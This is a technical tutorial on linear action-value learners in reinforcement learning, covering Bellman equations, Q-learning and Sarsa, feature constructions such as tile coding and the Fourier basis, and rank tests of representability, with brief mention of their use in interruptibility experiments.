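# Linear Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning: What It Can Represent and How It Serves Safety Experiments

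## What a linear action-value learner is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Many of its methods estimate how much reward each available action will lead to and then pick the action with the highest estimate. A linear action-value learner is among the simplest programs of this kind. It describes the current situation and a candidate action as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the products to estimate the reward that action will lead to. Many reinforcement learning systems worked this way before neural networks became standard. Researchers still use the method when they want to check a learner by hand, including in small safety experiments on how an agent's behaviour changes when a person keeps interrupting it.

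### The decision problem

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a discount, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward. At each step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a. *Learning to Play* (2026) summarizes this condition, the Markov property, as the absence of memory. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a requirement on the state more than on the world, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

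One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is its battery level, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search can run the battery flat only if it starts when the battery is low. Someone then has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

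A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy for the robot. To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and that number is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, A and B, with only one action available in each. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.5. If the agent starts in A, it receives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3. If it starts in B, it receives the same rewards one step later, so its return is half as large, 2/3.

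### Action values and the Bellman equations

The action value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. In the two-state example, with its single action, the action values are the two returns just computed. Nobody needs to sum an infinite series to find them, though, because a return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for a policy:

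Qπ(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ Qπ(s′,a′) ], where π chooses a′

For the two states, this gives Q(A) = 1 + 0.5·Q(B) and Q(B) = 0 + 0.5·Q(A). The solution is Q(A) = 4/3 and Q(B) = 2/3, as before.

Once the agent has a choice, the value of its first action depends on the policy it follows afterwards. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, the agent starts in a top state and can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back to the top, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. At a discount of 0.5, both loops have a value of 4/3. At 0.9, going right is better, because always going right has a value of 1.8/0.19, or about 9.47, and always going left has a value of about 5.26.

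The best achievable action values obey their own version of the equation, the Bellman optimality equation, in which the best next action replaces the policy's choice:

Qopt(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Qopt(s′,a′) ]

In the exercise at discount 0.9, Qopt(top, right) is 9.47, and Qopt(top, left) is 1 + 0.81 × 9.47, or about 8.67. Qopt(top, left) is well above 5.26, the value of always going left, because it is the return from going left once and then acting optimally.

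The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the estimates equal Qopt, this policy is optimal. The agent can follow it without knowing where its actions lead, which is the main advantage of learning values for actions and not just for states. Early in learning, however, the estimates are wrong, and a greedy agent may never retry an action it has underrated. The common remedy is the epsilon-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random among all actions with probability ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the greedy action has probability 0.95 and the other 0.05.

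### Q-learning and Sarsa in a table

An agent that knows the transition probabilities could solve the Bellman optimality equation directly. Usually it does not know them and has to learn from the transitions that it experiences. The simplest way is to keep a table with one entry Q(s,a) for every state and action, and to move an entry a little towards a better-informed target after each step. Two classic algorithms do this. After the agent has taken a in s, received r and arrived in s′, they make these updates:

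Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ], where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Sarsa and Q-learning differ only in which next action enters the target. Suppose Q(s,a) is 2, the reward is 1, and α and γ are both 0.5. In the next state, one action has an estimate of 6 and another has 2, and the agent, exploring, chooses the action worth 2. Sarsa uses the chosen action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the entry stays at 2. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 and the entry rises to 3.

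Sarsa is an on-policy method because it learns the values of the policy that generates the data, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows a more exploratory one. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Rummery and Niranjan published Sarsa in 1994 as "Modified Connectionist Q-learning", and Sutton later named it after the five items used in each update: state, action, reward, state, action.

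Sutton and Barto illustrate how the difference affects behaviour using a grid in which the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that never slips, but the agent kept falling off because it still explored. Sarsa learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training. Both algorithms worked as intended. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Sarsa under a fixed epsilon-greedy policy converges to the values of that policy, not to the optimal values. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up at the optimal route. The distinction matters when something other than the greedy policy, such as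 exploration, helps decide what happens next, and may also matter when a person overrides the agent's action.

Both updates also bootstrap, meaning that the target uses another estimate, Q(s′,a′), in place of the rewards still to come. This lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting until the end of a run to use the actual return, but an error in one estimate feeds into others. With a table, Q-learning's estimates still converge to the optimal action values, provided that the agent keeps updating every state–action pair and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

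### Where the table fails

A table with an entry for every state–action pair quickly becomes too large. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the table size for a robot with six state variables: two position coordinates, two velocities, battery level and distance to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each variable into only 20 bins and allowing five actions gives 20⁶ × 5, or 320 million entries. With ten variables, the count passes 50 trillion. Continuous variables can't be tabulated exactly, and using finer bins to preserve detail that may matter multiplies the number of entries.

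The experience needed to fill in a table is a bigger problem than the memory needed to store it, since more memory can sometimes be bought. Each update changes only one entry, so what the agent learns at a battery charge of 50% doesn't improve its estimates at 49%. In a large state space, the agent may never see the same state twice, and most entries would keep their initial values.

### The linear form

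A linear learner replaces the table by a feature vector x(s,a), a fixed list of numbers that describes the state and action, and a weight vector w of the same length. The estimate is their product:

Q(s,a) = w·x(s,a) = w₁x₁(s,a) + w₂x₂(s,a) + … + w_d x_d(s,a)

Bista's robot could use its six readings and a constant as features, with separate weights for each of the five actions. That makes 35 weights instead of 320 million entries, though so few weights may not be able to express the right action values.

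"Linear" refers only to the weights. The features may be any functions of the state and action, such as a square, a product of two sensor readings, or a yes-or-no test. If c is the battery charge and the features are 1, c and c², the estimate w₁ + w₂c + w₃c² is a parabola in c, but the learner is still linear because each weight only multiplies a number that doesn't depend on the weights. An estimate such as cos(w₁c) would not be linear, because the weight is inside the cosine.

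The table is a linear learner in which every state–action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so the product w·x(s,a) picks out one weight. *Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) uses this construction to treat tabular problems as a special case of linear ones. In the two-state example, the feature vectors would be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and the weights 4/3 and 2/3 would reproduce the action values exactly.

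Learning now means changing the weights. The update keeps the targets of Sarsa and Q-learning and multiplies the error by the feature vector:

w ← w + α [ target − w·x(s,a) ] x(s,a)

The feature vector appears in the update because it is the gradient of w·x(s,a) with respect to w, which is the rate at which the estimate changes with each weight. The larger a feature's value, the more its weight affects the estimate and the more the update changes that weight. A weight whose feature is 0 did not affect the estimate, so the update leaves it unchanged.

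### One update by hand

Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery charge c varies continuously from 0 to 1, and the robot can always choose between searching and recharging. Each choice is described by three features (x₁, x₂, x₃), which are (1, c, 0) for searching and (0, 0, 1) for recharging. The weights are (0, 4, 1) and the discount is 0.5.

At half charge, searching has the feature vector (1, 0.5, 0) and scores 0 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 2. Recharging has the feature vector (0, 0, 1) and scores 1, so the greedy robot searches. This time the battery runs flat and the reward is −3. After the rescue the robot is at full charge, where searching scores 4 and recharging scores 1.

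Q-learning's target is −3 + 0.5 × 4 = −1. The estimate was 2, so the error is −3. With a step size of 0.2 the weights change by 0.2 × (−3) × (1, 0.5, 0) = (−0.6, −0.3, 0), and the new weights are (−0.6, 3.7, 1). One bad search has shifted the value of searching at every charge:

| Charge | Searching, before | Searching, after | Recharging | Greedy action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 1 | recharge → recharge |
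| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.88 | 1 | search → recharge |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1 | search → search |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 1 | search → search |

The robot has never searched at a charge of 0.4, yet its greedy action there has changed. Before the update it would search at any charge above 0.25, and now it does so only above about 0.43. This is generalisation, the thing that the table lacked, and its size follows from a short formula. An update at (s,a) changes the estimate for any other pair (u,b) by

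α × error × [ x(u,b)·x(s,a) ]

The dot product of the two feature vectors measures how much the pairs share. For searching at 0.4 and at 0.5, it is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the estimate changes by 0.2 × (−3) × 1.2 = −0.72, as in the table. For recharging, the dot product is 0, so the estimate did not change. In the tabular case, the dot product is 0 for any two different pairs, so a tabular learner never generalises.

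The same sharing of weights also changes the target, which includes the estimate for searching at full charge. That estimate has dropped from 4 to 3.1, so the recalculated target is −1.45 instead of −1. The gap between the estimate being updated and its target has shrunk from 3 to 2.7, but it would have shrunk to 2.25 if the target had not changed. The convergence proofs for tables do not cover weights shared in this way, and results for the linear case tend to be weaker. For example, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove convergence to a bounded set rather than to the optimal values, under a particular kind of exploratory policy.

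In the last row of the table, the failed search took place at half charge, but the estimate for searching at full charge fell further, by 0.9 against 0.75. In Sutton and Barto's original robot, a search on a high battery carries no risk of running flat. If the same holds here, the estimate at full charge should not have fallen. The arithmetic is correct, but the features describe a full battery as a half-full one with a larger x₂. Two separate features for searching, one equal to 1 only below a charge of 0.6 and the other only from 0.6 upwards, would have prevented the −3 from affecting the estimate at full charge.

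## Building the feature vector

The designer of a linear learner has to decide how the features depend on the action and the state. We start with the action, because one natural way of including it makes the learner prefer the same action in every state.

### How the action enters

The can-collecting robot had separate weights for searching and recharging. This is the usual layout when there are only a few actions:

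Q(s,a) = w_a·x(s)

Here x(s) describes only the state, and w_a is the weight vector for action a. Programmers often store the same thing as one long vector with a block for each action, and set every block to 0 except the one for the action they are scoring. Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, did this for a chain of four numbered states in which the agent can go left or right. Their state features were 1, s and s², which gives

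x(s, left) = (1, s, s², 0, 0, 0)
x(s, right) = (0, 0, 0, 1, s, s²)

As with the robot, an update for one action never changes an estimate for the other. With d state features and m actions, the learner has d × m weights, and it must learn each action's weights from experience with that action alone.

The alternative is to compute features from the state and action together and use one weight vector for all actions. *RL with Generalization*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives the example of an agent that collects prizes and avoids monsters on a grid. One feature is 1 if the action would probably take the agent to a place where a monster could appear, and another is 1 if the action would probably take it into a wall. If the agent moves up and meets a monster, the update also lowers the estimate for moving left into a place where a monster could appear. To write features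 that transfer in this way, the designer has to know roughly what each action does.

If every action has a deterministic outcome, the features of the next state can represent the pair (s,a). *Linear Functions in RL, State-Action Features, and Eligibility Traces*, an online tutorial, describes this option and cautions that it fails when outcomes are random. It also fails if two actions lead to the same next state but earn different rewards, since both would get the same estimate.

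### Why adding action features to state features fails

It is tempting to join a list of state features x(s) to a list of action features y(a), such as a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The estimate is then a sum of two parts:

Q(s,a) = u·x(s) + v·y(a)

To find the greedy action, the learner compares two actions a and b in the same state:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = u·x(s) + v·y(a) − u·x(s) − v·y(b) = v·y(a) − v·y(b)

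Subtracting the estimated value of action b from that of action a cancels the state's contribution, so the difference is the same in every state. If a has a higher estimated value than b in one state, it does in all of them, and the greedy action never changes (apart from ties). This holds for any x(s), so neither better state features nor more data will help.

Suppose the robot's battery is either high or low, and the third column below gives the right action values. The additive layout has four features, one for each battery level and one for each action. If all four battery-action pairs count equally, weights of 3 for high, 0 for low, 1 for searching and 0 for recharging minimize the total squared error.

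| Battery | Action | Right value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 5 | 4 |
| High | Recharge | 2 | 3 |
| Low | Search | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | 1 | 0 |

Every estimate is within 1 of the right value, but the robot now searches when its battery is low. Adding a feature that equals 1 only when the battery is high and the action is searching fixes this. With weights of 2 for high, 1 for low, −1 for searching, 0 for recharging and 4 for the new feature, all four estimates are exact.

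The monster game has both state-only features and features that also depend on the action. One feature is 1 whenever the agent is damaged, whatever the action, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. Another is 1 only if the agent is damaged and the action leads towards a monster, so damage can change the agent's choice. The state-only feature still matters because it enters the learning target through the value of the next state. *RL with Generalization* points out that the linear function has to express how good future states are as well as which action is best.

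The same cancellation occurs between two state variables. Sutton and Barto give the example of balancing a pole on a cart. A high angular velocity is dangerous if the pole is leaning far over, but it can be good when the pole is near upright, where it means the pole is righting itself. Separate features for angle and velocity can't express this, so the feature vector needs features that combine them. The constructions below are general ways to supply such features. They build x(s) for a state with k numerical variables, and each action then gets its own copy.

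### State aggregation

State aggregation divides the states into groups and gives each group a feature:

xᵢ(s) = 1 if s is in group i, and 0 otherwise

Splitting the robot's charge at 0.6 produced two groups of states. Dividing each of k variables into m intervals produces mᵏ groups. Each update changes the estimate by the same amount for every state in one group and doesn't affect states in other groups.

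Sutton and Barto tested grouping states on a random walk over 1,000 states in a row, with a reward of −1 for leaving at the left end and +1 at the right. Each step jumps to one of the 100 nearest states on either side. The true value is nearly a straight line, but the estimate changed in steps because each of the ten groups of 100 states had a single value. In the leftmost group, the estimate was too high for most states because the walk visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, which biased the group's value towards state 100's higher true value.

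### Polynomials

A polynomial basis multiplies powers of the state variables:

xᵢ(s) = s₁^c₁ · s₂^c₂ · … · s_k^c_k, with each exponent c from 0 to n

There are (n + 1)ᵏ ways to choose the exponents. For two variables and n = 1, the features are 1, s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂. The product s₁s₂ lets the effect of one variable depend on the value of the other.

Polynomials suit values that change gradually across the whole state space. Lagoudakis and Parr used polynomials of degree 4, with five features for each of two actions, on a chain of 20 states with rewards at both ends. Their method, which refits the weights to a stored batch of experience after each change of policy, found the optimal policy. On a chain of 50 states with rewards only in states 10 and 41, the same features led to a fairly good but suboptimal policy, even with more data, because they could not closely fit a value function with two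 separate peaks. With ten bell-shaped features and a constant for each action, the method found the optimal policy or one very close to it. However, this used 22 features in total instead of 10, so the shape of the features may not explain the whole improvement.

Every polynomial feature except the constant varies over the entire range of states, so an update can have its largest effect far from the state that prompted it. Sutton and Barto advise against polynomials for online learning, where the weights are updated step by step as experience arrives.

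### Tile coding

Tile coding extends state aggregation by using several overlapping partitions, called tilings. Each tiling divides the state space into tiles and is shifted from the others by a fraction of a tile's width. As in state aggregation, each tile has a feature that is 1 if the state lies in that tile and 0 otherwise. Four tilings of 4 × 4 tiles give 64 features, of which exactly four are 1 in any state, so computing an estimate means looking up four weights and adding them.

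Updating one state's estimate also changes the estimates of other states, in proportion to the number of tiles they share with that state. Since x(s)·x(s) equals the number of tilings, N, a step size of 1/N moves the estimate all the way to its target in one update, and 1/(10N) moves it a tenth of the way.

The final estimate can be fine-grained even when the tiles are large. With N tilings, a shift of 1/N of a tile's width moves the state into a new tile in one of the tilings, so more tilings allow finer distinctions. In a related experiment, Sutton and Barto fitted a function with sudden steps using about 50 overlapping intervals, and compared narrow, medium and broad intervals. Early in learning, the estimates were smooth with broad intervals and bumpy with narrow ones. After 10,240 examples, the width made little difference to the estimates.

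The direction of the shifts also matters. If every tiling moves by the same amount along each variable, updates spread further along the diagonals. Sutton and Barto instead recommend shifting successive tilings by amounts proportional to the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one number for each variable. They also recommend using a number of tilings that is a power of 2 and at least four times the number of variables.

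A standard example of tile coding is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The state is a position and a velocity, and there are three actions. If each tile spans an eighth of the position range and an eighth of the velocity range, eight tilings give 8 × 64 × 3 = 1,536 features, plus some for extra tiles at the edges.

A grid of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables, just as a table does. One remedy is to use stripes, which divide one variable and ignore the others, although stripes alone bring back the additive problem. In an exercise with seven variables, Sutton and Barto combine eight striped tilings for each variable with two rectangular tilings for each of the 21 pairs, making 98 tilings. Another remedy is hashing, which pseudo-randomly assigns scattered tiles to the same weight. Hashing saves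 memory but can mix up unrelated states. Sutton and Barto say it often reduces performance very little because only a small part of the state space needs fine detail.

### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function replaces the yes-or-no tile with a bell curve around a centre:

xᵢ(s) = exp( −‖s − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

The feature is 1 at its centre cᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. A grid with m centres along each of k variables has mᵏ features. An update spreads smoothly to nearby states, and its effect is small beyond a few widths. Because the formula uses distance, the designer has to choose how much a difference in angle counts relative to a difference in velocity.

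Lagoudakis and Parr used a 3 × 3 grid of centres and a constant to balance a pendulum on a cart. With a copy of these for each of the three possible pushes, there were 30 features. After 1,000 short training runs with random pushes, the learned policy balanced the pendulum for about 2,850 steps on average, out of a maximum of 3,000. Q-learning used the same features and went through the same kind of data once, but its policy balanced the pendulum for only a few dozen steps. When Q-learning went through the data 100 times, its policy came close to 3,000 steps, so the features did not cause the failure after one pass.

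Estimates built this way are smooth, but they blur sudden changes and can miss detail between widely spaced centres. Sutton and Barto see little practical benefit in the smoothness. They add that the method takes more computation than tile coding and often performs worse with more than two variables.

### The Fourier basis

Konidaris, Osentoski and Thomas (2011), in *Value Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning Using the Fourier Basis*, proposed using cosine waves as features. After scaling every state variable to run from 0 to 1, the features are

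xᵢ(s) = cos( π cᵢ·s ), where cᵢ is a list of k whole numbers from 0 to n

Each list sets one wave's frequency along each variable. With two variables, (0, 0) gives a constant, (1, 0) gives a slow wave along the first variable, and (2, 1) gives a wave that depends on both. A full Fourier series would also need sines, but they drop out if the function is a mirror image of itself around 0. The designer can assume this because the scaled variables never go below 0.

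The order n is the highest frequency along any variable. In a third-order basis, each entry of cᵢ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a state with four variables has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 features. The cart-pole problem has four state variables, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It also has two actions, pushing left and pushing right, so a learner with separate weights for each action has 512 weights. *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, a notebook of experiments on interrupting a cart-pole learner, uses a third-order Fourier basis.

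The number of features can be cut by limiting how many variables each wave may depend on. The table shows the count per action for a third-order basis:

| State variables | All combinations | At most two variables per feature | One variable per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 | 256 | 67 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 436 | 31 |

Konidaris and colleagues write that using one variable per feature does little harm in many continuous problems, but all their experiments use the full basis. In the pole-balancing example, single-variable features could not express that the same velocity is good at one angle and bad at another.

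The paper's largest test was the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up using only its middle joint. It has four state variables, so bases of order 3, 5 and 7 have 256, 1,296 and 4,096 features. At each size, the agent learned better policies over 20 episodes with the Fourier basis than with polynomials or radial basis functions.

The waves fit poorly where the value function is flat or changes suddenly. Near a jump, high-order waves overshoot and oscillate, an effect called ringing. On Mountain Car, where the value function has a steep drop, the fifth-order basis started out worse than radial basis functions but ended up with a better policy.

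### How far one update spreads

The formula α × error × [x(u)·x(s)] lets us compare these constructions directly. Suppose the only state variable is the robot's charge, and an update at 0.4 raises the estimate there by 1. The table shows how much this update changes the estimates at four other charges. Tile coding uses four tilings, each shifted by 0.1 from the last, with tiles 0.4 wide. The other constructions have four features each, and the radial basis functions have evenly spaced centres and a width of 0.2.

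| Features | Charge 0 | Charge 0.3 | Charge 0.5 | Charge 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State aggregation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomials | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Tile coding | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Fourier basis | −0.13 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

State aggregation treats 0.3 and 0.5 differently, although both are 0.1 away from the update at 0.4, because a group boundary lies at 0.5. With polynomials, the estimate changes most at full charge. With the Fourier basis, an update that raises the estimate at 0.4 lowers it at charge 0. This drop depends on giving every feature the same step size. Konidaris and colleagues recommend dividing each wave's step size by the length of its frequency vector, ‖cᵢ‖, so that the weights on the slowest waves change fastest. The estimate at charge 0 then rises by 0.39.

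### Features from the problem or from data

None of these constructions requires knowing where the rewards are or which moves are possible. A designer who knows these things can often use far fewer features. If a wall divides a room, one feature that is 1 on one side and 0 on the other lets the value jump at the wall, which would take many cosine waves to approximate. A few such features are also easy to inspect. But the designer may leave out something that matters, and training cannot add it.

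Other methods derive the features from data. Proto-value functions, developed by Sridhar Mahadevan and Mauro Maggioni, come from a map of which states are next to each other. The agent explores and links any two states that it can move between. The method then forms a matrix L, the graph Laplacian, with each state's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. The features are eigenvectors of L, which are lists of values, one per state, that L only stretches or shrinks. For three states in a row,

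L = [ 1 −1 0 ; −1 2 −1 ; 0 −1 1 ]

and the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The first is constant, the second is a slope and the third is a dip in the middle. They resemble Fourier waves, but they follow the links between states instead of straight-line distance, so two points on opposite sides of a wall can have very different values. The designer keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which vary most gradually, and chooses how many to use.

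Konidaris and colleagues compared proto-value functions with the Fourier basis in a room where the agent had to walk around a wall. They gave the proto-value functions a perfect map, and the resulting value function captured the jump at the wall much more cleanly, but the agent with Fourier features collected more reward. On the acrobot, where the map had to come from experience, random exploration did not cover enough of the state space, so the researchers kept only the runs that reached the goal. Proto-value functions did slightly worse than the Fourier basis there, though the researchers acknowledge that they could have tuned them better.

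Bellman-error features take account of rewards as well. The learner fits its weights, measures how far each estimate is from its one-step target, and adds those errors as a new feature. In the two-state example, suppose the learner starts with one feature that is 1 in both A and B. It must give both states the same value, and the errors average zero when that value is 1. The errors are then

A: 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5
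B: 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5

The new feature is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. With a weight of 1 on the old feature and 2/3 on the new one, the estimates equal the true values, 4/3 and 2/3. In larger problems, the learner has to estimate the errors from samples, and it may need many rounds when the discount is close to 1. The features are also specific to one reward function and one policy, whereas proto-value functions can be reused when only the reward changes.

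Another approach starts with binary features and adds a combination of two of them when large errors keep occurring while both are 1. This can capture interactions that a weighted sum of the original features cannot, without listing every combination in advance. Neural networks learn the features along with the weights.

Researchers disagree about which construction to try first. Konidaris and colleagues recommend the Fourier basis because the designer has to choose little beyond its order. Sutton and Barto consider tile coding perhaps the most practical option on modern computers, and they say using every wave in the Fourier basis is feasible up to about five variables. Konidaris and colleagues did not include tile coding in their experiments, so their results don't resolve the disagreement. The full third-order Fourier basis is small enough to use for a cart-pole learner with four variables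 and no walls, but a separate test is needed to check whether its 512 features can express the right action values.

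## Testing whether the features can represent the right values

A linear learner's fixed features limit the action values it can represent, however long it trains. In a small problem with known rules, the designer can check before training whether the features can represent the right values. The check needs only the feature vectors and a table of those values.

### The span and the rank test

Suppose a problem has n state–action pairs and the learner has d features. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the pairs' feature vectors, so that each column corresponds to one feature. For a weight vector w, the product Xw lists all n estimates. This product is a weighted sum of the columns, and the set of all such sums is the span of the features.

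*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) describes the span as a linear subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin, such as a line or a plane. A table of n action values is a point in n-dimensional space. The dimension of the span is the rank of X, which is the number of linearly independent columns (columns that are not weighted sums of the others) and cannot exceed d. Bista's robot has 320 million table entries but only 35 weights, so the span has at most 35 dimensions and nearly every possible table lies outside it.

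In the two-state example, suppose the learner has a single feature, equal to 1 in A and 2 in B. Its span is the line on which B is worth twice as much as A. The true values, 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B, are not on this line, so no weight gives both. The nearest point on the line, by squared error, has a weight of 8/15 and values of about 0.53 for A and 1.07 for B. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this point the projection of the true values onto the subspace, which here is the line.

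The rank test decides whether any table q lies in the span. Add q to X as an extra column. If q is a weighted sum of the existing columns, the rank stays the same, and otherwise it rises by one:

q is in the span exactly when rank [X q] = rank X

For the two states, X has rank 1. Adding the true values as a second column gives a matrix with rows (1, 4/3) and (2, 2/3). Its determinant is 1 × 2/3 − 2 × 4/3 = −2, which is nonzero, so the rank rises to 2 and the feature cannot represent the true values. Adding a constant feature would raise the rank of X to 2, and the two features could then represent any pair of values. A weight of 2 on the constant and −2/3 on the old feature would give the true values.

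The designer also needs the target table. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations for all pairs form one matrix equation, Q = r + γPQ, where P holds the probabilities of moving from each pair to each next pair. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, prove that it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1:

Q = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

If there were two solutions, their difference D would satisfy D = γPD. Each entry of PD is an average of entries of D, so its absolute value cannot exceed the largest absolute value in D. Since γ is less than 1, multiplying by γ would shrink any nonzero entry, so D must be zero.

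When the test fails, a list of multipliers can show why. For the robot with additive features, the multipliers are 1 for high–search, −1 for high–recharge, −1 for low–search and 1 for low–recharge. Multiplying the entries of any of the four feature columns by these numbers and adding the products gives 0, so every table in the span also gives 0. The right values give 5 − 2 − 0 + 1 = 4, so they lie outside the span. The added high–search feature needed a weight of 4 to make up this difference.

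The additive features also show why rank matters more than the number of features. The two battery columns add up to the same column as the two action columns, so the four features have rank 3. The designer could add 1 to both battery weights and subtract 1 from both action weights without changing any estimate.

### Aliasing

Two situations are aliased if they have the same feature vector. Their rows in X are identical, so the learner must give them the same value. This is harmless if their right values are equal, and state aggregation relies on it. If their right values differ, the rank test fails, and neither more data nor a different learning algorithm can fix the problem.

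Suppose pressing a button is worth 1 in one situation and −1 in another, not pressing is worth 0 in both, and the features do not distinguish the two situations. If the first situation makes up 70% of the data, the estimate with the smallest average squared error for pressing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, so the agent presses in both. If the proportions were reversed, the estimate would be −0.4 and the agent would press in neither.

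Aliasing can also make random behaviour better than any greedy policy. For example, a robot might be in one of two rooms that look identical to it, one with a door on the left and the other with a door on the right. A wrong move leaves the robot where it is. A greedy policy with fixed weights always moves the same way, so it gets stuck in the room whose door is on the other side. A robot that picks a direction at random on each step gets out of either room in two steps on average.

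The rank test does not detect near-aliasing. If two situations differ by only 0.01 in a single feature and their values should differ by 1, a weight of 100 on that feature produces that difference, so the test passes. But an error of 0.001 in measuring the feature would change the estimated value by 0.1.

### Two lamps and a button

A linear learner can also fail when no states are aliased. Suppose an agent sees two lamps and should press a button if and only if exactly one is lit (exclusive or). The agent earns 1 for pressing correctly, −1 for pressing incorrectly and 0 for not pressing, and the episode ends after one choice. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one.

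The features are (1, x₁, x₂), and each action has its own weights. The action gap is the estimated value of pressing minus the estimated value of not pressing, so the greedy agent presses when the gap is positive. The gap equals b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where b, c₁ and c₂ are the differences between the two actions' weights.

| Lamps (x₁, x₂) | Gap with features (1, x₁, x₂) | Sign required | Gap after adding x₁x₂ |
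|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | b | negative | −1 |
| (0, 1) | b + c₂ | positive | 1 |
| (1, 0) | b + c₁ | positive | 1 |
| (1, 1) | b + c₁ + c₂ | negative | −1 |

The gaps for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 2b + c₁ + c₂, and so do the gaps for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule requires the first sum to be negative and the second to be positive, which is impossible. The contradiction depends only on the signs, so changing the sizes of the rewards would not remove it.

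With these features, the agent can choose correctly in at most three of the four cases, for example with b = −0.5 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. But if all four cases are equally common, the least-squares fit has a gap of 0 everywhere, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature solves the problem. The gap can then be

−1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂

which gives the values in the last column. The information was available all along, since the original features already distinguished the four cases, but a weighted sum could not combine it in the right way. In an aliased problem the information itself is missing, and no function of the existing features, linear or not, can recover it.

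A Fourier feature with frequency 1 along both variables, cos(π(x₁ + x₂)), can replace the product. It is 1 when the lamps match and −1 when they differ, so a weight of −1 on it gives the right gap. Fourier features that each use only one variable fail at any order, because the gap they represent is still one function of x₁ plus another function of x₂. If there are three lamps and the agent should press when an odd number are lit, features of at most two variables fail in the same way. Cutting the cart-pole basis from 256 features per action to 67 or 13 introduces this kind of limitation.

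### Optimal values, rankings and the values of every policy

People can mean several things when they say the features are "good enough." The table lists three requirements that they often confuse, with a way to check each one in a small problem.

| Demand | What has to exist | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | One weight vector that gives Qopt exactly | Rank test on Qopt |
| Ranking of actions | One weight vector that scores an optimal action highest in every state | Linear inequalities |
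| Values of every policy | For each policy, a weight vector that gives its action values exactly | Rank test on each policy's values |

Features that can express the values of every policy can express the optimal values, because the optimal policy is one of the policies. Features that can express the optimal values can also rank the actions correctly. However, features that can rank the actions correctly may not be able to express the optimal values, and features that can express the optimal values may not be able to express the values of every other policy.

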